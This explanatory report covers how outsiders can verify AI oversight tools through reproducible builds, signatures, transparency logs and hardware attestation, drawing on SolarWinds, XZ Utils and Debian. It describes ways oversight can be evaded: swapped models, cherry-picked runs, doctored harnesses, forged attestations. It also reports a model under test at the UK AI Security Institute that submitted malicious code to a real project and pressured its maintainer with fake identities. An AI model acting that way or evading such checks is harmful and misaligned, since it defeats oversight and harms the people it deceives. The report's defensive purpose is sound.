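# Verifying AI oversight tools: reproducible builds, transparency logs and hardware roots of trust

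## What it takes to trust an oversight tool

An oversight tool is software or hardware that people use to evaluate, monitor, log or limit an AI system. Examples include programs that ask a model test questions and score its answers, monitors that scan its actions for misuse, audit logs, and meters that count how much computing a data centre has done. Many of these tools run on machines owned by the company under oversight or by a cloud provider it pays, while regulators, customers and foreign governments see only the output. Verifying a tool means establishing from outside that it is the published version, that nobody has altered it and that it really ran. The techniques come largely from ordinary software security, where engineers developed them to protect against hackers and untrustworthy hosts.

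Suppose a laboratory announces that its new model has passed a safety benchmark, refusing 492 of 500 dangerous requests. The laboratory ran the test with version 2.1 of an open-source harness, which anyone can download and read. A harness is the set of components around the model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists prompts, tools, memory, retries and validators among them. In a benchmark, the harness usually also sends the questions and scores the replies. A reader who downloads version 2.1 can learn what that program would do, but not what happened in the laboratory.

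### What an outsider cannot see

The outsider cannot see whether the laboratory used that harness at all. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates self-reported evaluations as easy to arrange but says they provide "very little confidence" on their own. *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026), which covers research papers on language models, treats any run that only a paper's authors can perform as a weak point.

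If the laboratory did use the harness, someone may have changed it first, and small changes can move scores a lot. After Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, the ranking company Artificial Analysis began to accept multiple-choice replies worded "The best answer is A". The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that this revision raised Scout's score on the Artificial Analysis index from 36 to 43 and Maverick's from 49 to 50, though the models themselves had not changed. Token budgets matter too. OpenAI cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a model's performance on simulated cyberattacks improved by up to 59% when its allowance rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In a safety benchmark, the worrying edits would be more mundane. A rule that counts an empty reply as a refusal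 might be enough to distort the result.

The model that answered may not be the one that was announced. Something close to this happened when Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard of LMArena, where people vote between pairs of answers. LMArena afterwards said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to please human voters. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

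An outsider who questions a model can miss that it has been swapped for another. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested the available detection methods on models behind an API, the interface through which customers send prompts and receive replies. They trained classifiers to tell the output of four open models from that of quantized copies, which store the model's numbers at lower precision and cost less to run. Accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, about the same as guessing, although in earlier work the same kind of classifier had separated different models about 98% of the time. Asking a model its name revealed its family at best, and a hidden instruction could change the answer. The probabilities that a model assigns to each token are better evidence, but many providers do not release them. A provider that recognises benchmark questions can also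 send those to the genuine model and everything else to the cheaper one.

*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses the harder case where a provider swaps only a fraction of the replies, so no single response reveals the swap. The method looks for individual replies that stay improbable for the named model at every setting. A substitute model produces such replies, whereas an honest change of settings shifts the whole batch together. The method needs a batch of replies from a public service, so outsiders could not have used it on the laboratory's benchmark run, which took place where they could not send anything.

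The transcript may also be incomplete. The laboratory shows 500 requests and 500 replies, but it may have run the benchmark ten times and shown only the best run. If a model passes a single run with probability p, it passes at least one of n independent runs with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. A model that passes one run in five therefore has an 89% chance of producing at least one passing transcript in ten tries. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, LMArena's leaderboard, where a small group of favoured providers could test several variants privately and submit only the score of the one they preferred. In the paper's simulations, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points.

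### Hashes and signatures

Most of the remedies rely on two pieces of cryptography. The first, a cryptographic hash function, is a fixed procedure that turns a file of any length into a short number, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing even one letter gives a very different hash. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

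There are 2^256 possible hashes, roughly 10^77. More files than that are possible, so some must share a hash, but finding a file with the same hash as a given one would take on the order of 2^256 attempts. Finding any two files that share a hash takes only about 2^128 attempts, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of files tried. The lower figure applies when one party writes both files, such as a clean harness for publication and a doctored one for use, but even that many attempts is far from feasible.

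If the maintainers of the harness publish the hash of version 2.1, anyone can hash their own copy and compare. A match shows that the two files are identical, but it doesn't show whether the code is good, who wrote it or whether anyone ran it. A laboratory can also publish a hash of its transcript on the day of the test and release the transcript a year later. Readers can then check that nobody edited it in between, but they can't tell from the hash whether it was accurate in the first place.

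Someone who replaces a file on a download page can also replace the hash printed beside it. Digital signatures address this problem. The signer generates two related numbers, a private key to keep secret and a public key to share. Software uses the private key and the file's hash to produce a signature, which anyone with the public key can check against the file. Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the private key.

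A valid signature therefore shows that someone who held the private key, possibly a thief, signed exactly these bytes. To know whose key it is, one needs a certificate, which is a statement signed by another party. A valid signature also does not rule out a second, different version of the file, signed just as validly and sent to somebody else. Most importantly, signing a false statement does not make it true. *MemStrata* (2026), a report of benchmark results for an AI memory system, states that hashes and signatures detect changes from the trusted release but do not stop a malicious reporter from fabricating a run or picking favourable outcomes outside the harness.

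Both tools also depend on cryptography that nobody has proved unbreakable. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to survive quantum computers. The attack affects no production system. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards of NIST, the US standards institute. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, noted a day later that neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards or disclosed whether the flaws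 weaken them or break them completely. If a widely used signature scheme broke, attackers could forge software releases, log entries and hardware reports all at once, so anyone who designs an oversight scheme has to plan for replacing the algorithm.

### Five questions about one program

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A compiler turns it into the program a machine runs, which people can hardly read. That program passes through download servers and installers before it reaches the machine. Something can go wrong at every stage, so the outsider has five questions to ask about the laboratory's harness.

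1. Is the source sound? Reviewers read the code and its change history, looking for mistakes and for lines that somebody planted.
2. Does the program match the source? With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source in the same specified environment gets the same program bit for bit, and can compare.
3. Does everyone get the same program? The maintainers enter each release in a transparency log, a public, append-only record whose keeper cannot alter or remove entries without leaving evidence.
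4. Did the machine load it? In a measured boot, each stage of the start-up records a measurement, which is a hash of the next stage, before running it.
5. Is the machine's report genuine? In remote attestation, the hardware signs those measurements with a key that the chip vendor, the company that designed the processor, has certified.

A good answer to one question is of little use without good answers to the others. If the laboratory's machine produces a genuine report containing a hash, but nobody can reproduce the build, the outsider knows that some program ran but cannot connect it to the published code.

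The same approach can cover the model as well as the harness. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is a part of a processor or a virtual machine that the processor protects. A TEE is meant to be shielded from whoever runs the machine and to attest to the software it runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that a TEE hash the model's weights (the numbers produced by training) together with the code that runs them, at evaluation and again at deployment. Matching hashes would show that the deployed model is the one that was evaluated. In mid-2025, the paper estimated that this was one to four years away and left open whether existing AI chips were secure enough.

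Hashing a model takes more care than hashing a document. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that two models that behave differently could share a hash, even if no one has broken the hash function, when the rule for ordering the weights is imprecise or the machine hashes them too early in loading.

None of this shows whether the transcript is complete. A laboratory can run a fully attested harness ten times and publish only one result. Software that automatically enters every run in a transparency log would help, but Gloria Z observes that the same computer can start a second virtual machine with different software, and neither virtual machine can detect the other.

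### The trusted computing base

An outsider has to take some things on faith. The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. "Trusted" here means that the claim relies on these parts, whether or not they are trustworthy.

The list is long for the laboratory's benchmark. Gloria Z describes what runs before an application can start: code fixed in the processor, then firmware, then a bootloader, then the kernel at the core of the operating system. The benchmark also depends on the driver for the graphics processors that do the model's arithmetic, the software that runs the model, and the harness itself. A serious flaw in any of these could make the figure of 492 refusals meaningless even if every hash matched. Designers therefore try to shorten the list, for instance by leaving remote login and package managers out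 of the system image. But they cannot remove the root of trust, the component that everyone assumes behaves correctly because nothing beneath it can check it. In today's TEEs, the root of trust is the hardware and the keys of a few chip vendors.

### Whom to suspect

How many of these safeguards an outsider needs depends on the adversary. In the mildest case, an intruder from outside the laboratory breaks into a maintainer's account or a build server and alters the harness before the laboratory downloads it. Security engineers call this a supply-chain attack because it reaches its victims through software they already trust. The laboratory is one of the victims, so it will willingly check signatures, compare builds and consult logs.

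A dishonest operator is harder to deal with. The operator is whoever runs the machines that host a tool or model and controls their software, which in the example is the laboratory. It can download a clean harness, verify every signature and then edit the code. Evidence therefore has to come from something the operator's software cannot overrule, which is why measured boot and attestation are needed. But the operator also has the hardware in its building. According to Gloria Z, the designers of trusted hardware were thinking mainly of software attacks, and cloud companies deter physical tampering with cameras and locked cages. Those measures offer little protection when the suspected operator controls them.

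The hardest adversary to defend against is a state that may influence a chip vendor. A government that wanted to train a forbidden model in secret could have physical access to data centres, a large intelligence service and leverage over the company that certifies the chips' attestation keys. Anyone who can obtain or certify such a key can in principle produce a valid attestation for any software, without possessing the chip.

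Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, grade audits of AI companies by how much deception they could withstand. In a "limited assurance" audit, which the paper calls the peak of current practice and prices at roughly $300,000 to $600,000, auditors take the company's representations largely at face value. They could catch a careless error but cannot detect intentional concealment. "Moderate assurance" adds months of work, in which auditors reproduce a sample of the company's own evaluations and check that they examined the deployed model, but they still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. "High assurance" would catch most concealment, though not a compromised hardware supply chain. Only "very high assurance", with hardware attestation and tamper-evident logs, is meant for agreements between rival states. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered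 it not yet feasible, but possible by late 2027 if heavy investment began soon.

### Integrity and confidentiality

Integrity means that nobody has altered the software or its results, and confidentiality means that nobody has read anything they were not supposed to. Oversight mostly needs integrity, because the outsider wants to know that the harness, the model and the transcript are what the laboratory claims.

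Commercial TEE products are sold mostly for confidentiality. Hospitals rent them so that the cloud company cannot read their records, and AI companies use them to convince customers that staff cannot see their chats. The same products can be used for oversight because, in Gloria Z's words, "you can't have privacy without integrity". A program running inside a TEE could still forward every message to another server, so the seller has to prove which program is running. The priorities still differ, since a flaw that lets an eavesdropper guess who is chatting from the timing of the traffic is serious for a private assistant but barely affects a benchmark score.

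Some evaluations also need secrecy. A developer who has seen the test questions can train a model to behave well on just those questions, or to hide what it can do. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that would keep the questions from the developer and the weights from the evaluator, and release only the final result to both. Even when the questions can be public, integrity depends on keeping the key that a processor uses to sign attestations secret inside the chip, because anyone who extracts it can sign a report for software that never ran.

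## SolarWinds and XZ Utils: code changed between source and release

Programmers usually keep source code in a repository, a shared store that records every change and who made it. To publish a release, someone compiles a copy of the code or packages it for others to compile, then signs the result. Attackers tampered with this release process at the software company SolarWinds in 2020 and in XZ Utils, a free compression package, in 2024. Both times the signatures were valid, and anyone who read only the repository would have missed at least part of the attack.

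### SolarWinds: a clean repository and an infected build server

SolarWinds sells Orion, a software suite that companies and governments use to monitor their networks. According to *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, administrators commonly give Orion wide privileges so that it can monitor everything, which made it a valuable target. An AI monitor with access to all of a company's traffic would attract attackers for the same reason.

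The attackers planted a program, which investigators named SUNSPOT, on the server that compiled Orion. CrowdStrike, a security company that helped with the investigation, analyzed the program in *SUNSPOT*. When the server began to compile Orion, SUNSPOT replaced one source file with a version that contained a backdoor, a hidden way into the machines that would run the finished product. Afterwards it restored the original file. It also had safeguards to keep builds from failing, since a failed build might have made SolarWinds' developers suspicious.

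On 14 December 2020, SolarWinds told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the malicious code had entered through the build system and "was not present in the source code repository". Board Cybersecurity's *2020-12-14 SolarWinds Corp Cybersecurity Incident* (2020) reproduces the filing. CISA found that the company had then signed the compiled file with its genuine certificate, so customers who checked the signature correctly concluded that the update came from SolarWinds.

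SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, published in January 2021 and named after the backdoor, dated the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019. By May 2021 investigators had evidence that the attackers had been inside for at least nine months before October 2019, when they made a test run by inserting code into an Orion release, according to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*. The attackers inserted the backdoor into builds from 20 February 2020, and customers received it in updates between March and June. In June the attackers removed their code from SolarWinds' systems.

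Nobody identified the backdoor for another six months. Two customers reported problems that SolarWinds later thought might be connected to it. The company investigated one of these reports with the customer and two security firms but did not find the cause.

FireEye, a security company and one of the victims, discovered the attack after detecting an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020, according to the US Government Accountability Office's summary, *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*. FireEye announced the breach on 8 December, TechTarget reports, and four days later one of its executives told SolarWinds' chief executive about the flaw in Orion. On 13 December CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect affected devices. In April 2021 the US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

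About 33,000 of SolarWinds' more than 300,000 customers used Orion. SolarWinds first estimated that fewer than 18,000 of them might have installed the malicious version (Krebs on Security, 2020). That number came from download records, so it is an upper limit. Some customers who downloaded the update never installed it, and others put it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor could not contact its makers. SolarWinds later estimated, from a sample of internet address lookups, that the attackers had used the backdoor to hack fewer than 100 customers, and it says that US government estimates agree. CISA also found signs that the same attackers had entered some networks by other routes, so the campaign may have had more victims.

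### What a second build of Orion would have shown

An independent rebuild would have exposed the change. Compiling the same source on a clean machine would have produced a copy of Orion without the backdoor, and its hash would not have matched that of the signed release. A 1974 US Air Force review of the Multics operating system, cited in Russ Cox's *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security*, had already noted that an attacker might best hide a change in the compiled program and leave the source alone. The change would survive only until somebody recompiled the source, but most installations had no reason to do that.

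The comparison works only if the build is reproducible. If every build of Orion recorded the time or the machine's name, two untampered copies would have different hashes, and the backdoor would be one difference among many. The second machine must also be inaccessible to the attackers, which was far from certain at SolarWinds, where they had obtained login credentials and accessed staff email accounts.

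Checking a release by rebuilding it also requires a clean compiler. In 2015 researchers found an altered copy of Xcode, Apple's software for building apps, on Chinese file-sharing sites. It added malicious code to every iPhone app it compiled, and Cox reports that the code got into at least two widely used apps. A second developer with the same altered copy could have rebuilt such an app and noticed nothing.

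Finally, rebuilding software requires its source code. Orion is proprietary, so its customers could not have rebuilt it. After the attack, SolarWinds began to build its software in three separate environments, with separate credentials, and to compare the results. An attacker would now have to compromise all three in the same way. But customers still have to trust that the company makes the comparison and acts on a mismatch. Regulators would be in the same position with an AI developer's in-house monitor, unless the developer let an auditor rebuild the code.

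### XZ Utils: a trusted maintainer and a doctored archive

XZ Utils compresses files, and many programs use its library, liblzma. Debian, Fedora and some other Linux distributions had modified ssh, which administrators use to log in to remote servers, in a way that indirectly loaded liblzma. A backdoor in the library could therefore let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in.

Cox, who led the development of the Go programming language, reconstructed the campaign from public records in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). Lasse Collin had designed the XZ format in the 2000s and had maintained the software since. On 29 October 2021, an account named Jia Tan sent its first contribution to the project, which was harmless. A second contribution a month later appeared to fix a problem with reproducible builds.

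In spring 2022 other accounts began to complain that patches were waiting too long and that XZ needed a new maintainer. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health issues and that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". The complainers' email addresses appear almost nowhere else, and Cox thinks the accounts were probably fakes created to push Collin into sharing control. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the repository directly, and in March 2023 published a release for the first time.

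The attack itself began on 23 February 2024, when Jia Tan added binary files to the repository that were supposedly samples for testing the decompressor but contained the backdoor in disguised form. XZ already had many binary test files, and reviewers cannot read them the way they read source code. The next day Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 as a release archive, a bundle of source files that distributions download and compile. This archive included a modified build script, absent from the repository, that put the backdoor into the library during compilation. Release archives normally contain some generated files that the repository lacks, so the extra script did not look suspicious.

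Jia Tan also signed the archives for 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, as Collin confirms in *xz backdoor*, a statement he wrote under his account name, Larhzu. The signatures were genuine and Jia Tan was an official maintainer, but the signatures still helped afterwards to distinguish Jia Tan's releases from Collin's. Debian's packaging system also checks source downloads against stored hashes. Cox points out that the attacker therefore could not alter an existing version and had to publish a new one for distributions to adopt.

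Several Linux distributions shipped the backdoored XZ Utils. Debian added version 5.6.0 to its unstable branch on 26 February and to its testing branch on 5 March, and the backdoored library also reached Fedora Rawhide and the Fedora 40 beta. Linux Compatible also lists security notices from Kali, Arch and Gentoo. Julien Malka, who helps to develop NixOS, writes in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (2025) that the malicious version went out to NixOS users. However, the backdoor could not take over ssh on Arch, Gentoo or NixOS, because they do not link ssh to the library. Most of the other affected systems were pre-release versions.

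Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor because it slowed down ssh logins. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, describes logins on Debian that used a lot of processor time, and unexplained errors from Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory faults. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund, who is not a security researcher, first suspected that someone had compromised Debian's own package, then traced the problem to XZ. Debian learned of the backdoor on 28 March 2024, and the public learned of it a day later.

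Malka attributes the discovery to Freund's diligence "and maybe luck". The attacker had not intended the half-second delay, and few people would have investigated it. Jia Tan had published version 5.6.1 on 9 March to get rid of the Valgrind errors, and asked Ubuntu to adopt it the day Freund wrote to Debian.

Cox argues that with a few more months, the backdoored ssh would have been running in sensitive places all over the world. But on 5 March the developers of systemd, the component that linked ssh to liblzma, had accepted a change that would have removed the link, so the attack depended on distributions shipping the bad library before they picked up that change. Debian responded to the backdoor by going back to an older version and rebuilding its build machines in case the malware had spread to them. Collin published clean releases on 29 May.

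### Which source to rebuild from

Rebuilding from the release archive would not have revealed the backdoor. Two people who compile the same compromised archive in the same Debian environment get the same backdoored program, so their hashes match. The check has to start from the repository, where reviewers can see what changed and when.

Malka argues that comparing archives with their repositories file by file to find tampering also turns up many legitimate differences, since maintainers often add manual pages and ready-made configuration scripts. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025) calls checking these differences across a whole distribution "hard and boring work for humans", who could spend the time on the real source instead. PostgreSQL, the database project Freund works on, has made its packing step reproducible, so anyone can regenerate its archive from the repository and compare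 the two. But each project's maintainers have to set this up, and Malka expects adoption to be slow.

Malka proposes a test that distributions could run without the maintainers' help. They would compile the program once from the archive and once from a snapshot of the repository, then compare the results. An extra manual page shouldn't affect the compiled program, but an injected backdoor would. XZ's build is reproducible, so a mismatch would have been a strong warning.

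Patrakov (2024) ran nearly the same test on Arch, which had switched its XZ 5.6.1 package from the release archive to the repository on 28 March 2024. The library's machine instructions were identical in the old and new packages. Patrakov concluded that neither copy had the backdoor, because the malicious script acted only when packages were built for Debian- or Fedora-type systems, but asked others to confirm this. If Patrakov was right, the comparison missed the malicious script in the release archive because the script had no effect on Arch. To catch such an attack, both builds have to run in the environment that the attacker targeted.

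### When the repository itself is bad

In the SolarWinds attack, the source was sound but the build was tampered with, so the program did not match its source. If the source itself is tampered with, the program can match it and still be malicious. Most of the XZ attack fell between these two cases. According to Collin's statement, the disguised test files were harmless without the script in the archive, so a build from the repository would not have contained the ssh backdoor.

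A build from the public repository would still have included a fault that Jia Tan introduced. On 28 February 2024, Jia Tan made a change there with a small typo in a check for Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program can do. The typo made the check always fail, so the affected builds of the xz program lacked that protection. Cox could not tell why the attacker wanted this. Anyone who rebuilt XZ from the repository would have reproduced the fault exactly, and the hashes would have matched. The record lists Collin as the committer of the change, and Cox thinks he probably overlooked the typo.

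A benchmark harness is open to the same problem. If a contributor skews a scoring rule in the public source, every honest build will contain the skewed rule, and only someone who reads the code closely will find it. The untrusted contributor may now be an AI system. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), a model under test at the institute submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code.

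## Debian: rebuilding software to check it

A rebuild exposes tampering only if honest builds come out identical, and most software needs work before its builds do. Debian, a Linux distribution that volunteers maintain, has been doing this work since 2013 for an entire operating system, which now has about 42,000 source packages, each containing a program's source code and the instructions for compiling it. In May 2026 Debian began keeping some packages out of its next release because their rebuilds did not match.

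### Why honest builds differ

A compiler usually translates the same code in the same way. The output can still differ because build tools also copy details of the machine and the time of the build into it.

| What differs | How it gets into the program | How developers remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Tools write the current date into files and archives | Tools use a fixed date instead, such as that of the last change to the source |
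| File order | Each type of disk format lists a folder's files in its own order, and archive tools keep that order | The build sorts the list first |
| Folder names | Compilers record the folder that held the source, such as /home/alice/project | The compiler replaces the folder name with a neutral one |
| Parallel work | Several processes run at once and finish in a different order each time | The build puts their results in a fixed order |
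| User and language settings | Archives store user IDs and permissions, and text encoding varies with the language setting | The build sets standard values |
| Tool versions | A newer compiler may generate different instructions | The builder records the exact versions, and the rebuilder installs them |

Timestamps cause most of the problems in reproducing builds. Levsen (2026), who has worked on reproducibility since 2014, put "timestamps, timestamps, timestamps" at the top of his list of causes in the talk *Reproducing Debian in the real world*. The usual remedy is SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, a setting that gives build tools a fixed time to use instead of the clock, but it only helps with tools that check for it. The Reproducible Builds project, which coordinates this work across Debian and other systems, defined the setting in 2015.

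For *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026), Benedetti and colleagues built 4,000 packages from each of six collections under varying conditions. Only 2.1% of the Java packages from Maven came out identical, and none of the Ruby packages from RubyGems did. Setting SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH raised those shares to 92.6% for Maven and 97.1% for RubyGems. The packages hardest to make reproducible were those that run their authors' own code during the build, for instance to put the current time into a version number.

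Developers also deliberately vary build conditions to find hidden causes of differences early. A tool called disorderfs shuffles the order in which a disk lists its files. Another, reprotest, builds a package repeatedly while changing the time zone, user ID, language and machine name.

### A rebuild, step by step

1. When one of Debian's build machines compiles a package, it also writes a .buildinfo file. This lists the processor type, the build settings and the exact version of every package that the build depended on.
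2. A rebuilder, who has a separate machine, downloads the source and the .buildinfo file. A program called debrebuild then sets up a clean system with the listed versions.
3. The rebuilder compiles the source in that system.
4. The rebuilder hashes the new package and compares the result with the hash of the package that Debian distributes. If the two match, the check is finished.
5. If they differ, a tool called diffoscope unpacks both packages layer by layer and shows where they diverge. In two Java archives, for example, it might find one compiled file with Tuesday's date in one copy and Wednesday's in the other.

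If the rebuilt package matches the official one, the official build machine added nothing that the rebuilder's machine did not. A mismatch proves much less, because a stray date is a far more likely cause than an attack. Levsen's slide on the causes of mismatches does end with the remark that "there might be backdoors".

Few users will rebuild an operating system themselves, so most have to rely on somebody else's result. Levsen presented reproduce.debian.net, a service that has rebuilt Debian's official packages since 2024, and asked his audience whether they really wanted to rely on him alone. He counted five or six such services for Debian and asked for more.

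In its June report, Reproducible Builds (2026) described a demonstration of repro-threshold, which stops a Debian computer from installing a package unless enough independent rebuilders have signed a statement that they reproduced it. The demonstration uses two rebuilders, and all of the package's dependencies must pass too. A strict rule would be inconvenient today. It would have refused 60 of the 2,268 packages installed on the sample system in Levsen's talk because they were not reproducible.

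Rebuilding also gets harder with time. The July report from Reproducible Builds (2026) summarises a study of F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps. Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had already confirmed as reproducible, the oldest from 2018. They rebuilt 83%, and 94% of those were still identical, so about 78% of the original set passed again. Missing dependencies caused 76% of the failed rebuilds. An auditor who may need to check an evaluation harness years after a test should therefore keep copies of the source and everything else the build used.

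### Debian's rule of May 2026

Jérémy Bobbio, known as Lunar, organised a session on reproducible builds at Debian's 2013 conference. The Bitcoin and Tor projects had already shown that the method could work for a single program. When developers first rebuilt Debian's packages in bulk that September, 24% matched. By January 2014 the figure was 67%, because repairs to a few shared packaging tools had fixed thousands of packages at once. Most later progress came from patching packages one at a time. Levsen counts 4,347 fixed reproducibility bugs. In Debian's tests, 93.2% of the packages in the 2017 release were reproducible, and 96.9% of those in the 2023 release.

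From 2017 Debian's policy said that packages "should" build reproducibly but did not require it. Debian's *bits from the release team*, a message of 10 May 2026, announced that Debian "must ship reproducible packages" and that enforcement had begun the day before. New versions enter Debian's unstable branch first and later migrate to testing, the branch that becomes the next stable release. The software that controls migration now blocks any new package that reproduce.debian.net cannot reproduce. It also blocks an update to a package already in testing if the package used to be reproducible and no longer is.

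The rule is narrower than the announcement's wording suggests. Packages that were already in testing and have never been reproducible can stay there, because the release team does not yet remove packages for this failure. Levsen (2026) wrote in *bits from the release team (Debian)*, on the project's mailing list, that a release with every package reproducible on all eight processor types was still "a few more years" away.

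Maintainers can also ask for an exception. Gevers (2026), a member of the release team, tells them in *Re: bits from the release team* to file a bug report with the team explaining why they cannot fix the problem. The team can exempt whole groups of packages, as it had done for components of the installer, or ignore the results for a particular processor type.

On 9 May 2026, reproduce.debian.net could reproduce 98.3% of the packages in testing that run on any processor, and 97.2% of those compiled for amd64, the processor type found in most PCs and servers. The rate was about 91% for two less common processor types, ppc64el and riscv64. It was lower for security updates to the current stable release, at about 83%, although that branch is small and only 15 of its source packages failed on amd64. Still, urgent fixes are the updates people are most likely to install without waiting for a check.

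The rule would probably catch a SolarWinds-style attack on one of Debian's build machines, but not a doctored source archive like the one used in the XZ attack.

### What "the same environment" leaves out

Since reproduce.debian.net installs the recorded versions of everything, a pass does not show that a package would come out the same on a different system. A separate stress test deliberately varies the conditions, and 95.4% of Debian testing's amd64 packages passed it, according to the Reproducible Builds results page. *reproducible builds in language package managers* calls reproduce.debian.net the stricter test. Gevers acknowledges that some people call it the easy one, but argues that it answers the question users care about, which is whether anyone can reproduce the programs they actually run. He is right in the case of an outsider checking an oversight tool. The stress test is more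 useful to developers, who want builds that still match when conditions change.

The recorded environment includes a compiler, which the rebuilder installs already compiled. A rebuild would expose a compiler that somebody had altered only on Debian's build machine. But an altered official copy would go unnoticed, like the doctored Xcode, because the rebuilder would install it too. In a paper quoted in the June report from Reproducible Builds, Muto and Suzaki warn that rebuilding "may reproduce unintended or compromised builds without detection".

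### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's answer

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described the worst version of this problem in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. Suppose a malicious compiler adds a backdoor whenever it compiles a particular program, such as the one that checks passwords. It also inserts its malicious instructions into every new version of itself that it compiles. The attacker can then delete every trace of them from the compiler's source. Reviewers will find nothing there, and everyone who rebuilds the password program with this compiler will get the same backdoored result.

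Thompson concluded in his lecture that no amount of checking source code protects against a malicious build process, according to *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025). The paper traces the idea of a compiler backdoor to the 1974 Multics review.

David Wheeler's answer, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler with a different origin. Suppose an auditor wants to check compiler A, a 100-kilobyte file that its developers say they made by compiling A's published source with A itself. The auditor has an unrelated compiler, T.

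1. The auditor compiles A's source with T and gets a new compiler, B. T generates bulkier instructions than A does, so B is 130 kilobytes and cannot match A. But B should behave as A's source specifies, which means that it generates compact instructions.
2. The auditor compiles A's source again, this time with B, and gets compiler C. If A is honest, C is 100 kilobytes and matches A bit for bit, because both came from the same source and the same rules for generating instructions.

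If A contained Thompson's backdoor, some of its 100 kilobytes would be instructions that are not in its source code. T has no code to insert them, so B and C would not contain them. C might then be 98 kilobytes, and its hash would differ from A's.

A must give the same output every time, or an A with no backdoor could fail the test. T can have flaws, but it must compile A's source correctly and must not contain the same backdoor. This is much easier to believe if different people wrote T in a different decade. Hugenroth and colleagues point out that the method doesn't settle where to find a trusted compiler or a trustworthy machine to run the test on.

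Some compilers are now easy to check by rebuilding. Since 2023, the tools for the Go programming language have been identical whatever machine builds them, after Cox's team removed ten causes of variation. *reproducible builds in language package managers* reports that Andrew Ayer independently verified more than 2,600 builds of these tools and all matched.

Bootstrappable builds reduce the need for a trusted compiler by starting from a program so small that a person can check every byte. Developers use it to build a slightly more capable tool, then a simple compiler, and so on up to a modern one. The chain sometimes has to include old software. For example, the small compiler tcc can compile GCC, the standard free compiler, only up to version 4.7, so developers build that version first and use it to compile later ones. In 2022 the distribution GNU Guix became able to build itself from a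 starting program of 357 bytes, though that program still has to run on a processor and an operating system that somebody else made.

### Python packages and GPU software

Python is the usual language for AI software, including evaluation harnesses, and most people install Python packages from PyPI, the Python Package Index. Debian compiles its packages on its own machines and can require a .buildinfo file for each. PyPI accepts files that maintainers have built on their laptops or on a hosted service, so it often has no record of how they built them.

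In *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, Cannon (2026), who helps set Python's packaging standards, lists the gaps. PyPI distributes wheels, which are ready to install, and source archives called sdists. Neither records which version of the public source code it came from. Wheels have a place to list the tools that built them, but sdists would need a new format for this. Cannon suggests that the programs that pack wheels should fill in the list automatically, so maintainers have no extra work. Companies that rebuild packages for their own use could then report each success to PyPI, which would display it beside the file. Unlike Debian's release team, he wants reproducibility to remain a perk and never a requirement.

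A package written entirely in Python needs these checks too. Cannon notes that a compromised packing program could insert malicious code into the wheel even though nothing is compiled.

Dietrich and White (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, measured how well outsiders can rebuild software without such records. They ran two automated tools, Macaron and Google's OSS Rebuild, on 10,449 popular PyPI releases that contain only Python code. Macaron produced a wheel for 68.0% of the releases, and 15.4% of those wheels were identical to the published ones. OSS Rebuild produced a wheel for 56.5%, and 19.1% of those were identical. Each tool therefore reproduced only about one release in ten exactly, compared with nearly all of Debian.

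Dietrich and White found most of the differences in files that describe the package. One such file names the version of the program that packed the wheel. Another lists the hash of every other file, so a change anywhere in the wheel also changes this list. Dietrich and White wrote a tool, daleq4py, that ignores such differences. Among rebuilds from matching source code, it accepted 60.2% of Macaron's wheels and 78.9% of OSS Rebuild's. The tool is useful, but anyone who relies on it has to trust its rules about which differences are harmless. An attacker would look for a harmful change that the rules ignore. The researchers also had to add a defence against packages that forge the tool's own labels.

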